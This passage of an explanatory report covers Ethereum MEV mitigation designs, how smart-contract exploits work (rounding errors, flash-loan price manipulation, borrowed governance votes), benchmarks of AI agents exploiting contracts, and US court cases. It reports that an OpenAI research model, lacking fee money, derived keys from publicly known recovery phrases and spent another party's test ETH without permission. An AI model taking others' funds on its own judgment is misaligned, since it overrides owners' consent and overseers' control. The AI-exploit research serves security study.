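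The alternative to a committee is a processor with a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read. The processor signs a certificate that shows which program is running there, so users can check that a builder runs one that doesn't leak or reorder their trades. Flashbots and two partners launched BuilderNet, a shared builder that works this way, in November 2024. *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that a cheap device attached to the memory can extract signing keys from such processors. With a forged certificate, an attacker could join BuilderNet, read users' transactions and trade ahead of them undetected. The attack needs physical access to the machine, which a dishonest operator has.

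A mathematical proof that the right program ran would need no special hardware. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs had become possible for neural networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made the networks 10 to 20 times slower to run. Such a proof also wouldn't show that the operator kept the inputs secret.

### Paying users for their own trades

When a user sells 10 A to the pool for 9.09 B, the next arbitrageur gains 0.91 by bringing the price back to the market level. An order-flow auction sells the right to make that trade and gives most of the money to the user. MEV Blocker passes on 90%. If competing bots bid the whole gain, the user gets another 0.82, for a total equivalent to 9.91 B, close to the 10 that the market price implies.

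In other auctions, professional traders compete to fill the order itself. *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions* (2024) compared trades on two large trading services with simulations of the same trades on an ordinary route. Users of the services did 0.04% to 0.05% better on average, or $4 to $5 on a $10,000 trade. Most of the benefit went to large trades.

Bots in these auctions have to learn something about a trade to bid on it, and what they learn can also help them attack it. Heimbach and colleagues suspect these auctions of leaking private trades to sandwich bots on Ethereum.

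### Did extraction fall, or did someone else get the money?

| Design | What it targets | Measured effect | New problem | Who must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EIP-1559** | overbidding, secret discounts | shorter waits, more even fees | tips become an auction in a rush | nobody new |
| **MEV-Boost** | advantage of large validators | small validators share the income | two or three builders dominate | relay and builder |
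| **EIP-7732 (scheduled)** | power of relays | only tests so far | builders may withhold blocks | majority of a committee |
| **EIP-7805 (postponed)** | censorship | none yet | possible risks for validators | one committee member |
| **Arrival order** | sandwiches | none found on Arbitrum | race for speed | sequencer |
| **Timeboost** | spending on speed | income for the treasury, but falling | two bidders win over 90% | sequencer and auctioneer |
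| **Batch auction** | sandwiches, speed | depends on who can join | one trader may subsidise another | operator and solvers |
| **Threshold encryption** | reading trades early | no large measurement | undetectable early decryption | enough committee members |
| **Trusted hardware** | reading trades early | researchers broke it in 2025 | forged certificates | chip maker and machine's owner |
| **Order-flow auction** | arbitrage after a trade | 0.04–0.05% better prices | leaks to bidders | auction operator |

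Several of these designs only redirect the extracted money. MEV-Boost passes it to validators, Timeboost to a treasury, and order-flow auctions to the users whose trades created it. That can still be an improvement, because an arbitrage profit returned to the user does more good than one a bot spends on a faster connection.

The clearest evidence of a real fall in extraction comes from trades sent privately. Heimbach and colleagues count almost 60 sandwich attacks on public Ethereum trades for every one on a private trade. People who send trades privately may also differ in other ways, such as setting tighter price limits, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Private orders also give the leading builders the advantage that keeps newcomers out.

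Partial fixes can fail, as one did on Solana. In March 2024, the company Jito Labs shut down a service that let bots see pending Solana transactions, because bots were using it for sandwich attacks. Millions of attacks followed anyway, so the bots had evidently found other ways to see pending trades.

Arrival order and private submission have the best records against sandwich attacks, but both require trusting an operator that can read every trade not to exploit that information. Arbitrum's sequencer, for example, could insert its own trades. A company with a reputation and steady fee income has reasons not to, but Sun and colleagues' doubts about reputation apply here too. The two Ethereum proposals reduce the need for such trust by giving the job to committees of validators, but neither would stop a builder from sandwiching a trade it can read.

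EtherWorld's *Hegotá Should Complete the Holy Trinity of Censorship Resistance* argues for combining EIP-7732 and FOCIL with encrypted transactions because each protects a transaction at a different stage. FOCIL's inclusion lists would force builders to include a trade but leave its contents readable. Encryption would hide the contents, but without an inclusion list builders could still leave the trade out. Of the three, only EIP-7732 is part of a scheduled upgrade.

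## How are open-source contracts exploited, and how much can AI agents do alone?

Sandwich bots exploit the order of transactions, while the contracts they trade with work as intended. Other attackers look for cases where a contract's own rules produce an outcome its designer didn't want. These attacks work because the designer made a false assumption, for example that rounding errors are too small to matter.

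### Arithmetic that looked harmless

Contracts on Ethereum calculate with whole numbers, so they have to round. The error is usually tiny. Rounding 1,000,000.9 down to 1,000,000 loses less than a millionth of the amount, but rounding 9.9 down to 9 loses 9%.

Balancer is a decentralized exchange whose pools issue tokens that represent shares in their assets. Some of its pools convert their balances to a common scale before a calculation and then convert the result back. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) found that the two conversions rounded inconsistently, which distorted the price of the share tokens. On 3 November 2025, an attacker made the effect of the rounding large enough to drain the pools, although a comment in the code had described that effect as "expected to be minimal", according to Rekt's *Balancer*. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) reports losses of more than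 $125 million, including those of projects that had copied Balancer's code, and says that about $45 million was reportedly recovered.

Developers' rule of thumb for such cases was to round in the protocol's favour. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) warns that this is no longer enough, partly because it can be hard to tell which direction favours the protocol. Suppose a contract pays out 100 divided by 9.9, or about 10.1. Rounding 9.9 down to 9 looks cautious, but it raises the payment to about 11.1.

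Attackers can also exploit integer overflow. A contract stores each number in a fixed amount of space, and in older code a result that doesn't fit wraps around to a small number. If the largest number is 255, for example, 250 + 10 gives 4. In January 2026, an attacker used an overflow to take about $26 million from Truebit, a company that sells computing services to other blockchain projects. A faulty overflow check led to the much larger loss at the exchange Cetus in 2025.

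### A price that one trader can set

A lending contract must value a borrower's collateral. If it takes the price from an exchange pool, anyone who trades with that pool can change the valuation.

The pool again starts with 100 A and 100 B, and each B is worth 1 A. A trader who buys 50 B pays 100 A, which leaves the pool with 200 A and 50 B and raises its price to 4 A per B. A lender that relies on this price would value the trader's 50 B at 200 A. If it lends up to three-quarters of that value, the trader can borrow 150 A against collateral that would sell for 50 A elsewhere.

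Normally, few people could afford to move a large pool this far, and arbitrageurs would soon push the price back. Flash loans remove both obstacles. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. Almost anyone can therefore control millions of dollars for one transaction, and no arbitrageur can trade between its steps.

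In February 2020, attackers used flash loans twice in four days against bZx, a lending and trading platform, and took about $1 million in total. In the first attack, bZx made a large trade at a very bad price because a safety check failed to stop it. In the second, bZx accepted a dollar-linked token as collateral at about twice its normal value, just after the attacker drove up the price.

Developers can protect a contract from price manipulation by averaging prices over many blocks or combining prices from several markets. But an average reacts slowly to real price changes, and someone with enough money can still manipulate the price in a thinly traded market over a longer period, as a trader did at Mango Markets in 2022.

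### Votes on loan

Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to stay at one dollar, gave votes to people who deposited assets with it. A proposal at least a day old could take effect immediately if it had two-thirds of the votes. The rule was based on the assumption that anyone with that many votes would also have a lasting interest in the project.

On 17 April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in flash loans, deposited it, and received more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk. They then approved a proposal, submitted the day before, that transferred Beanstalk's assets to them, and repaid the loans in the same transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept less than half.

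Beanstalk's one-day wait came before the vote, so depositors had no time to react once they could see who had won. A wait between the vote and its effect would have let them withdraw or object. Counting only votes that people held before the proposal appeared would have excluded the borrowed ones. Both remedies have a drawback, because a project sometimes needs to act quickly, and Beanstalk's emergency rule was meant to allow that.

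### Which assumptions fail most often?

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 541 exploits from 2020 to 2026 by the flaw a repair would have to fix. The exploits come from DeFiHackLabs, a public collection that reproduces past attacks as runnable code.

| Flaw | What the designer assumed | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounting error** | the contract's own calculations are right | 32% |
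| **Price manipulation** | the current market price is honest | 23% |
| **Access control** | only authorised callers can use a powerful function | 18% |
| **Input validation** | callers supply acceptable inputs | 17% |
| **Reentrancy** | nobody can call the contract again before it has finished | 9% |

In March 2023, an attacker made $8.6 million by exploiting an input-validation flaw in the SafeMoon token's contract that let anyone destroy other people's tokens. The best-known reentrancy attack was on The DAO in 2016.

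The categories in the table are less distinct than they appear. Balancer's problem began with rounding, but BlockSec describes the root cause as price manipulation. The AI models that Huang and colleagues tested confused these two categories more often than any other pair. Almost all the attacks in the collection fit into a single transaction, so it can't show how common attacks on voting are.

### Contract flaws and stolen keys

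Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted more than $3.4 billion in thefts in 2025, according to The Record, and linked $2 billion of that to North Korea. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) gives $2.51 billion for 2025 and $8.74 billion for 2026 up to the start of November.

Most of the 2026 total seems to come from October. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that the security company PeckShield counted $6.48 billion in losses that month and $268.8 million in November. Losses were much lower earlier in the year. The Block's *Crypto hack theft falls 7% in June to $76 million* (2026) cites an estimate of well over $750 million for the year up to that point, almost all of it from two attacks in April that investigators linked to North Korea. For the third quarter, EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) gives one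 count of $1.28 billion from 268 incidents and another of $1.18 billion from 107. The dollar totals are similar despite the very different incident counts because a few large thefts make up most of the losses.

These totals include thefts that had nothing to do with a contract's rules. In the largest theft of 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit after tampering with what its key-holders saw on their screens, which led them to approve a transfer. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the security company CertiK attributed $207.6 million of the $268.2 million lost in November 2026 to breaches of wallets, which hold the keys to people's funds. Flaws in contracts therefore accounted for at most 23% of that month's losses.

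Contract exploits are more numerous than these sums suggest, but most are small. In Huang and colleagues' collection, the median attacker made $49,000. Together, the attackers made $1.1 billion in about six years, nearly half of it from one case. The collection is incomplete, and an attacker's profit can be less than the victims' loss. Even so, better contract code would probably have prevented only a minority of recent losses.

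### What AI agents can do in a simulation

Contracts are a convenient test of AI hacking skills because researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood just before an attack, let an agent try to hack the copy, and measure how much the agent would have stolen.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this in December 2025, in a project by Anthropic's fellowship programme and MATS, a research training programme. Their benchmark, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent gets the contract's source code, information about its balances, a million units of the network's currency and an hour to work. It succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units.

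With up to eight attempts each, ten models together exploited 207 of the contracts. Their training data could have included descriptions of many of these attacks, so the researchers looked separately at 34 attacks that took place after the models' training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together solved 19 of these, for a simulated gain of up to $4.6 million.

Two of the cases account for 92% of the money, so the total is a poor measure of skill, and the finding that the models' takings doubled every 1.3 months is weaker. The amounts still reveal differences that a success rate would miss. In one of the two cases, GPT-5 took $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus went on to attack every pool that had the same flaw.

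Somebody had already exploited a flaw in each of these contracts. A real attacker doesn't know which contracts are vulnerable, so Xiao and colleagues also ran two agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw. Both agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. The search cost $3,476 with GPT-5, or $1.22 per contract, so the profit was $218.

That profit depends on having no competition. On a live network, a bot could see the attack waiting in public, copy it and get in first. But the researchers selected the contracts with only a few simple filters, and choosing more carefully would have saved money. The cost of an attack is also falling. Over four generations of Claude models, the median amount of text a model had to process for a successful exploit fell by 70%.

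### A second benchmark and its critics

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (February 2026) presented a broader test, built with the investment company Paradigm. It uses 117 serious flaws (120 in later accounts) from 40 security audits, mostly from public competitions among auditors to find bugs. Agents have three tasks: finding the flaws, repairing them without breaking the contract, and exploiting them on a local test network. The exploit task covers only 24 flaws.

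GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploit task, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 six months earlier. Finding flaws was harder, and the best agent detected 45.6% of them. OpenAI noticed that agents sometimes stopped searching after finding one flaw, but when draining a contract they had a clear goal and could keep trying until they reached it.

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits contracts, reviewed the more recent part of the benchmark and found that at least four of its "serious flaws" could not be exploited. In one, an attacker was supposed to be able to push a balance below zero so that it wrapped around to an enormous number, but the contract's version of Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, cancels any calculation with such a result. In another, a user was supposed to be able to cancel an order twice and get two refunds, but the contract rejects the second cancellation.

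Four errors in 120 can change a score by at most 3.3 percentage points, but that is enough to reorder closely ranked models. OpenZeppelin's other, more important objection is that most of the audits were public before the models' training ended, so a model might have remembered a flaw instead of finding it.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested AI agents in March on 22 attacks that took place after every model in the study was released. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, identified the flaw in 13 of 20 cases, a better result than on the original benchmark. But when five agents tried to exploit each of the 22 contracts, with up to six hours per attempt, all 110 attempts failed.

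The agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan. Some gave up after several failed transactions. Others couldn't combine the loans, permissions and trades that a profitable attack needed.

Peng, Wu and Zhou conclude that fully automated auditing is not close. Their result of zero is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they tested only 22 cases and ran most agents once. Scores on the original benchmark also varied a lot between studies. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 41% to 50% in their exploit test, depending on how much reasoning they allowed, and 71.0% in OpenAI's. They accessed the models through an intermediary, which may have affected the results.

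### Why do the results differ so much?

In a June 2026 study, Huang and colleagues tested later models on 200 past attacks. They told each agent which function had the flaw and what type of flaw it was. The agents could run a tool that reported the profit their latest attempt would make. On average, Codex with GPT-5.5 captured 43.7% of the original attackers' profit, and Claude Opus 4.7 captured 42.3%.

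| Study | Cases | What the agent received | Exploit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Xiao and colleagues** | 34 attacks after training cutoffs | source code, balances, ample funds, up to eight attempts | three models together solved 19 |
| **OpenAI** | 24 flaws from audits | source code, simplified test network | best agent scored 71.0% |
| **Peng, Wu and Zhou** | 22 attacks after the models' release | copy of the real network, no hints | none of 110 attempts succeeded |
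| **Huang and colleagues** | 200 attacks from 2020 to 2026 | location and type of flaw, profit-checking tool | best agent captured 43.7% of the profit |

Much of the difference comes from how much help the agents received. In Peng, Wu and Zhou's test, the agents had to find the flaw, look up the state of the network and obtain the tokens they needed. In the other tests, the researchers had done some of this work for them. The original EVMbench study measured the effect of help directly. GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% when it was told which mechanism was broken, and to 95.8% when it was also told how success would be judged.

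Memory also explains some of it. Opus 4.7 captured 44.9% of the profit in attacks from before 2025 and 38.8% in later attacks. Huang and colleagues treat the later attacks as new to all their models, but this can't be entirely right, because OpenZeppelin puts the training cutoff of Opus 4.6, another model in the study, at May 2025.

In *Beyond Copying*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents rely on copying published attacks. They rebuilt 203 known cases and changed the conditions for an attack, for instance by making users register first, so that the flaw remained but the published attack no longer worked. Agents with access to the public answers scored 10.9 percentage points lower on average after the change. Copying therefore inflates the scores, though most of the agents' success remained.

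In simulations, agents can often turn a known flaw into a working attack for a few dollars. GPT-5.5 cost $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.37 and still captured 36.6% of the profit, so an attacker doesn't need the most expensive model. The tests provide less evidence about whether an agent can carry out a large attack from start to finish. Newer models have since replaced all the ones in Peng, Wu and Zhou's study.

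### Have AI agents attacked real contracts?

Some agents already carry out cyberattacks with little human help. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks on all kinds of software between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. In 25 of them, AI ran the attack on its own. The database rates AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 attacks, and it can include only attacks that someone noticed and reported.

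The evidence that attackers use AI against contracts is more circumstantial. DL News reports that some developers blame AI for a series of attacks on old contracts, including Truebit's, which had been running for about five years. AI would make it easy to search through thousands of forgotten contracts. But Truebit's flaw was an overflow, a familiar kind that a person could have found. Rekt's *Truebit* reports that the same wallet had drained another project twelve days earlier, which suggests an experienced attacker but doesn't show which tools they used.

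Defenders may have little time to respond to a flaw. Xiao and colleagues' agent found two new flaws, and four days after it found one of them, a real attacker exploited that flaw and took about $1,000. It is unknown whether the attacker used AI.

In one documented case, an AI agent took someone else's test cryptocurrency without being asked to and without exploiting a flaw in a contract. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an internal model a programming task in June 2026. The model was allowed to deploy a contract on the Sepolia test network but had no test currency for the fee. After failing to get some for free, it worked out the keys to accounts that used publicly known recovery phrases, found one with enough funds and spent them.

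The model justified its decision by pointing out that the currency had no market value. OpenAI discovered the incident three months later. It concluded that a model can replace the owner's permission with its own judgement about whether anyone will be harmed. Anti-theft rules in a contract's code would not have helped, because the network treats anyone with the right key as the owner.

### Does it help to hide the code?

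Publishing a contract's source code helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can also study a contract whose source code is unpublished, because its compiled code, or bytecode, has to be public so that validators can run it. Programs called decompilers turn bytecode back into something closer to source code. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* describes how language models can then search the result for flaws much faster than a person could.

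In June 2026, Chainalysis counted $36.7 million in losses at five projects whose contract source code had not been public. Truebit lost the most, $26.2 million. Huang and colleagues found that only bytecode was public for 116 (21%) of the 541 exploited contracts they studied.

Secrecy doesn't stop attacks, but these figures can't show whether it reduces them without a count of the unpublished contracts that escaped. Xiao and colleagues' selection gives a rough idea for one network. Of 39,000 tokens traded there in September 2025, about 40% had no published source, compared with 21% of exploited contracts. The difference might mean that secrecy offers some protection, or only that developers usually publish the code of contracts that hold a lot of money because investors want to read it.

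The effect of publishing source code on defenders is easier to judge. Volunteers looking for bugs have much less reason to decompile a contract than attackers, who can earn millions by doing so. Publication also lets outsiders help. For the other new flaw that Xiao and colleagues' agents found, an anonymous volunteer withdrew the money at risk and returned it to its owners. A contract that hides its source also loses much of the benefit of being a readable institution, because other agents can't easily check what they are committing themselves to.

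### The case for continuous auditing

An audit before launch covers one version of the code at one time. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) note that OpenZeppelin had audited earlier versions of Balancer's code, before the developers introduced the flaw. The danger can also change while the code stays the same. One flaw in Xiao and colleagues' experiment was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the token's pools held more money. Truebit's contract was in place for years before anyone emptied it.

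AI makes repeated checks affordable. In Huang and colleagues' study, searching for flaws with GPT-5.5 cost $1.30 per contract. At that price, checking a contract daily would cost about $475 a year, a trivial expense for a project that holds millions of dollars.

However, outside auditors have weaker incentives than thieves. Xiao and colleagues measured a cost of $1,738 for each vulnerable contract found. A thief breaks even by stealing that much, but an auditor who receives a reward of, say, 10% of the money at risk breaks even only when $17,380 is at risk. Thieves could therefore profit from searching smaller contracts that auditors would lose money checking, unless the owners paid for the checks.

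Regular checks would also miss many flaws. GPT-5.5 named both the right function and the right type of flaw in only 37.5% of cases. Running more agents doesn't fully solve this, since they tend to miss the same flaws. In Peng, Wu and Zhou's study, every agent missed the same four of the 22 flaws, while almost all of them found six others. These benchmarks also don't penalize false alarms, so they don't measure how much time developers would waste on them.

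Peng, Wu and Zhou recommend using agents for a first pass and leaving flaws specific to a project's design to human auditors. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the security researcher Schneier (2025) draws a more radical conclusion from Xiao and colleagues' results. He has long considered smart contracts a bad idea because having people involved in a process helps protect it. A bank employee can question a strange transfer, whereas Balancer's contracts kept paying out for more than an hour.

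Repairing a flaw may be harder than finding it. In the original EVMbench study, GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of the flaws once it knew which mechanism was broken. Huang and colleagues gave their agents similar information and a record of the attack, but the best agent produced a working repair in only 23.4% of cases. This test was stricter because the repaired contract had to handle real past transactions from ordinary users. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the attacks but passed the full test in 1.1% of cases, because most of its repairs also blocked legitimate users.

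Many contracts can't be repaired. Only 153 of the 541 in the collection were designed to let the owner replace the code. For the others, finding a flaw helps only if someone can warn the users or move the money before an attacker takes it. Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developer of the contract that lost $1,000 but couldn't find a way to make contact.

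## Do courts treat the code as the whole of the rules?

If an attacker empties a contract before anyone repairs it, the users can still go to court. The obvious defence for an attacker who called only functions open to everyone is that the code allowed it.

The slogan for this defence is "code is law". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made the phrase famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), but he used it to mean that software controls behaviour, much as laws, social norms and prices do. For example, AOL, then a leading online service, limited its chat rooms to 23 people, so members could not gather there in a large crowd. Lessig concluded that the public should care who writes the code, and that lawmakers might have to step in when its effects were bad.

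Blockchain users later turned the phrase into a claim about what is permitted. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes this claim as the theory that any activity on blockchain software is permissible if it follows the logic of the code. This doesn't follow from Lessig's point, just as a faulty lock that lets a stranger open a door doesn't give the stranger a right to what is inside.

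People can, however, agree to be bound by the code. Under the terms of The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum in 2016, the fund's code took precedence over any description of it. When users have no written agreement, a court has to work out what they owed each other.

### Borrowing without a promise to repay

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. Users could borrow against the gains on their open trades. To value those trades, the platform relied on an oracle that took the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, from several exchanges. On 11 October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg exploited this in about half an hour:

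1. Eisenberg used one account to sell a huge number of MNGO perpetuals to another account, which Eisenberg also controlled. A perpetual is a contract whose value follows the token's price, so whatever one account gained, the other would lose.
2. Eisenberg then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied the oracle. Few people traded the token, and its price rose more than tenfold.
3. The account that had bought the perpetuals now showed an enormous gain. Eisenberg used it as collateral to borrow about $110 million that other users had deposited, and withdrew the money.

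Suppose the trader's two accounts trade 100 million perpetuals with each other at 4 cents each, and the price rises to 54 cents. One account is up $50 million and the other is down $50 million. The gain and the loss cancel out, but the trader can borrow against the gain and abandon the account with the loss, giving up only the deposit in it.

Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. On 23 May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three convictions.

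Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and Subramanian found too little connection with the New York district where the case was tried. This part of the ruling didn't establish that the trades were lawful, and a court elsewhere could in principle try the charges again.

Subramanian acquitted Eisenberg outright of wire fraud. The offence requires a material misrepresentation, which is roughly a falsehood that could influence the recipient's decision. Prosecutors argued that Eisenberg had made two such misrepresentations.

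- **By borrowing, Eisenberg implied an intention to repay.** Subramanian found no evidence that Mango required users to promise repayment. It had no terms of service. As DL News quotes the opinion, "There was just the word 'borrow,'" and the label could equally have been "access collateral".
- **By borrowing, Eisenberg implied that the collateral was valuable.** Subramanian replied that the platform measured the collateral's value automatically, so Eisenberg had told it nothing untrue.

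Prosecutors appealed against the wire fraud acquittal and filed their argument on 22 December 2025. The appeal appears to be still undecided in early December 2026. According to DL News, prosecutors argue that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay. They also cite instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep their "Health Ratio" above zero until they had repaid. In their view, Mango's program was no different from the software a bank uses to approve loans, and people controlled it, since they paused it after the exploit.

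The user guide is their best evidence, but it is ambiguous. A health ratio compares an account's assets with its debts. Lending contracts usually enforce such a ratio themselves, by selling a borrower's collateral when it drops too low. The guide might therefore have imposed a duty on borrowers, or only described what would happen if the ratio fell. In ordinary use the difference hardly matters. Someone who borrows 75 against collateral worth 100 and never repays loses the collateral, and the lenders are no worse off. A separate duty to repay matters only when the collateral is worth less than the loan, as Eisenberg had arranged.

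Even Subramanian did not accept the code as a complete defence. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court considered the permissions in Mango's code only when assessing conduct on Mango. It judged the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. A contract's code can shape what its users may expect of each other, but outsiders who trade the same token elsewhere never accepted that code.

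### A trap for sandwich bots

The second American case concerned the system that assembles Ethereum's blocks. The brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno ran validators that used MEV-Boost. In MEV-Boost, a relay reveals a block's contents only after the validator has signed its header, a short summary of the block. In April 2023 the brothers took about $25 million from sandwich bots in 12 seconds.

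Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, summarises the court's account. The brothers first sent eight bait transactions, which the bots tried to sandwich. When it was the brothers' turn to propose a block, their validator signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The Ultrasound relay released the block's contents without checking those fields. A block with such a header is invalid, so the network would not accept it. That gave the brothers time to submit a different block, in which the bots' purchases went ahead but the brothers' own trades replaced the bait.

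A constant-product pool with no fees, like the one in the earlier sandwich example, shows how the trap worked. It again starts with 100 A and 100 B, but here A is a dollar-linked currency and B is an obscure token that people trade only in this pool.

| Step | A in pool | B in pool | Trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | |
| Bot pays 100 A, expecting the bait to follow | 200 | 50 | 50 B |
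| Brothers sell 150 B instead | 50 | 200 | 150 A |
| Bot sells its 50 B | 40 | 250 | 10 A |

The bot loses 90 A. Without the bot's purchase, the brothers would have received only 60 A for their 150 B, so they gain exactly what the bot loses. Prosecutors gave the jury a more extreme example, in which a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

In May 2024, prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and related offences, in the first federal case of its kind. The brothers asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that trades are not misrepresentations. Law360's *USA v. PERAIRE-BUENO* quotes them describing the charges as "far removed from the heartland of wire fraud". The case still went to trial.

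The prosecution relied partly on the "honest validator" theory, under which anyone who acts as a validator implicitly represents that they will follow the protocol. Ethereum's specification uses the phrase "honest validator", but computer scientists call any participant honest if it follows the protocol, whatever its motives, and a specification that describes honest behaviour doesn't by itself make anyone promise it. Coin Center (2025), a group that campaigns on cryptocurrency policy, filed a brief against the theory. According to *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026), Coin Center's Peter Van Valkenburgh worried that the theory would let the government write its own code of conduct for validators.

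The jury could not agree, and the trial ended in a mistrial after 18 days (Okoth, 2025, *Mistrial in $25 Million Ethereum ‘Sandwich Bot’ Case*). Pearl (2026) writes in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* that the court had picked older, highly educated jurors for their ability to follow the jargon, but some of them still lost sleep and cried over the case.

On 16 November 2026 the judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted both brothers. Clarke ruled that, even on the reading of the evidence most favourable to the government, prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation. The ruling dealt with two possible candidates:

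- **The zeros in the header.** These were false, but they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never looked at them.
- **The signature.** Prosecutors treated it as a commitment that the brothers had broken. Clarke replied that they had ignored what a commitment means on Ethereum. Signing a header identifies the validator, so that the network's economic incentives can work.

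On Clarke's reading, the signature made the brothers liable to a penalty but wasn't a promise. It made cheating expensive, which is one of Shepsle's two sources of credibility, but not impossible. The penalty was also too small. Their validator could lose at most its deposit, then worth about $60,000, for signing a second block, while the brothers stood to gain about 400 times as much.

Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design but held that this was not fraud. Clarke described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" that lacks the safeguards of regulated markets and, Toon reports, also compared the case with Eisenberg's.

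The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke as saying that the court did not consider whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. An acquittal also does not settle civil claims, in which the bots' owners would face a lower standard of proof. A claim for the return of property may not require a false statement.

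The acquittal is final for the brothers. In *United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co.* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that the government can't appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury has deadlocked. Eisenberg's case is different because the jury convicted, and an appeals court could restore its verdict. The same appeals court hears appeals from both judges' courts, so a government win in Eisenberg's case could weaken Clarke's reasoning in later cases.

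### When does a lie matter to a program?

Clarke's reasoning about the header has the odd consequence that a lie about a fact the program could verify tends to be either harmless or irrelevant. If the relay had checked the two fields, the false values would have made it refuse to release the block, and nobody would have lost anything. Because it didn't check them, the false values were immaterial. Something similar happened at Mango, where the platform calculated the value of the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had nothing to lie about.

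Fraud law should still protect programs that rely on facts they can't check. Suppose applicants to a lending contract must report their income, and the contract lends more to those who report a higher figure. A false figure changes what the contract does and so costs the lenders money. The same would be true if an oracle's operator knowingly reported a false price. But if someone buys a token to push up its real market price, the oracle's report is accurate, so prosecutors have to rely on the law against market manipulation.

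Designers therefore can't rely on fraud law to make up for a check they left out. The reasoning would probably also protect the sandwich bots that lost money to the brothers, because a sandwich bot worsens the user's price but makes no statement to the user.

### A conviction over faulty code

By contrast, another jury in the same city convicted a cybersecurity consultant from Maryland of fraud and money laundering on 7 October 2026, after about two hours of deliberation. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that the victim was Uranium Finance, a decentralized exchange that closed after losing more than $53 million in two thefts in 2021.

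The larger theft exploited a mistake by Uranium's developers, who had copied another exchange's code and changed a constant from 1,000 to 10,000 in some places but not in the check on the product of a pool's balances. The check therefore accepted a product 100 times too small. In a pool of 100 A and 100 B, it would have let the product fall from 10,000 to 100, so a trader could pay 1 A and take about 99 B.

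The consultant's defence resembled Eisenberg's. In July 2026, he told the judge that the charges were faulty because he had done nothing malicious with the exchange's code, according to Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears*.

The legal question was different, however. Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* describes the case as depending on computer fraud. US law makes it a crime to damage a computer deliberately and without authorization, and prosecutors can prove this without showing that the defendant lied to anyone. The defence therefore had to argue about damage, and it told the jury that the exchange had suffered none.

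That argument has some basis. The legal definition of damage covers harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs and systems. Uranium's contracts ran the same code after the thefts as before, and every balance they recorded was the correct result of that code. Someone who identifies the system with its code can therefore say that nothing broke. The jury evidently preferred the view that the system was a working exchange and that the thefts stopped it from being one.

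A jury's verdict is weaker evidence of the law than a judge's reasoned opinion, and Eisenberg's conviction lasted only about a year. But the Uranium case suggests that the choice of charge matters a great deal. Its central charge may not have contained the element of wire fraud on which Eisenberg and the Peraire-Buenos won. Clarke's remark about uncharged crimes leaves open the same approach in other cases.

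### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

In the American cases, one side had looked for a weakness and planned how to use it, whereas in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) Singapore's highest court dealt with a windfall that neither side had planned.

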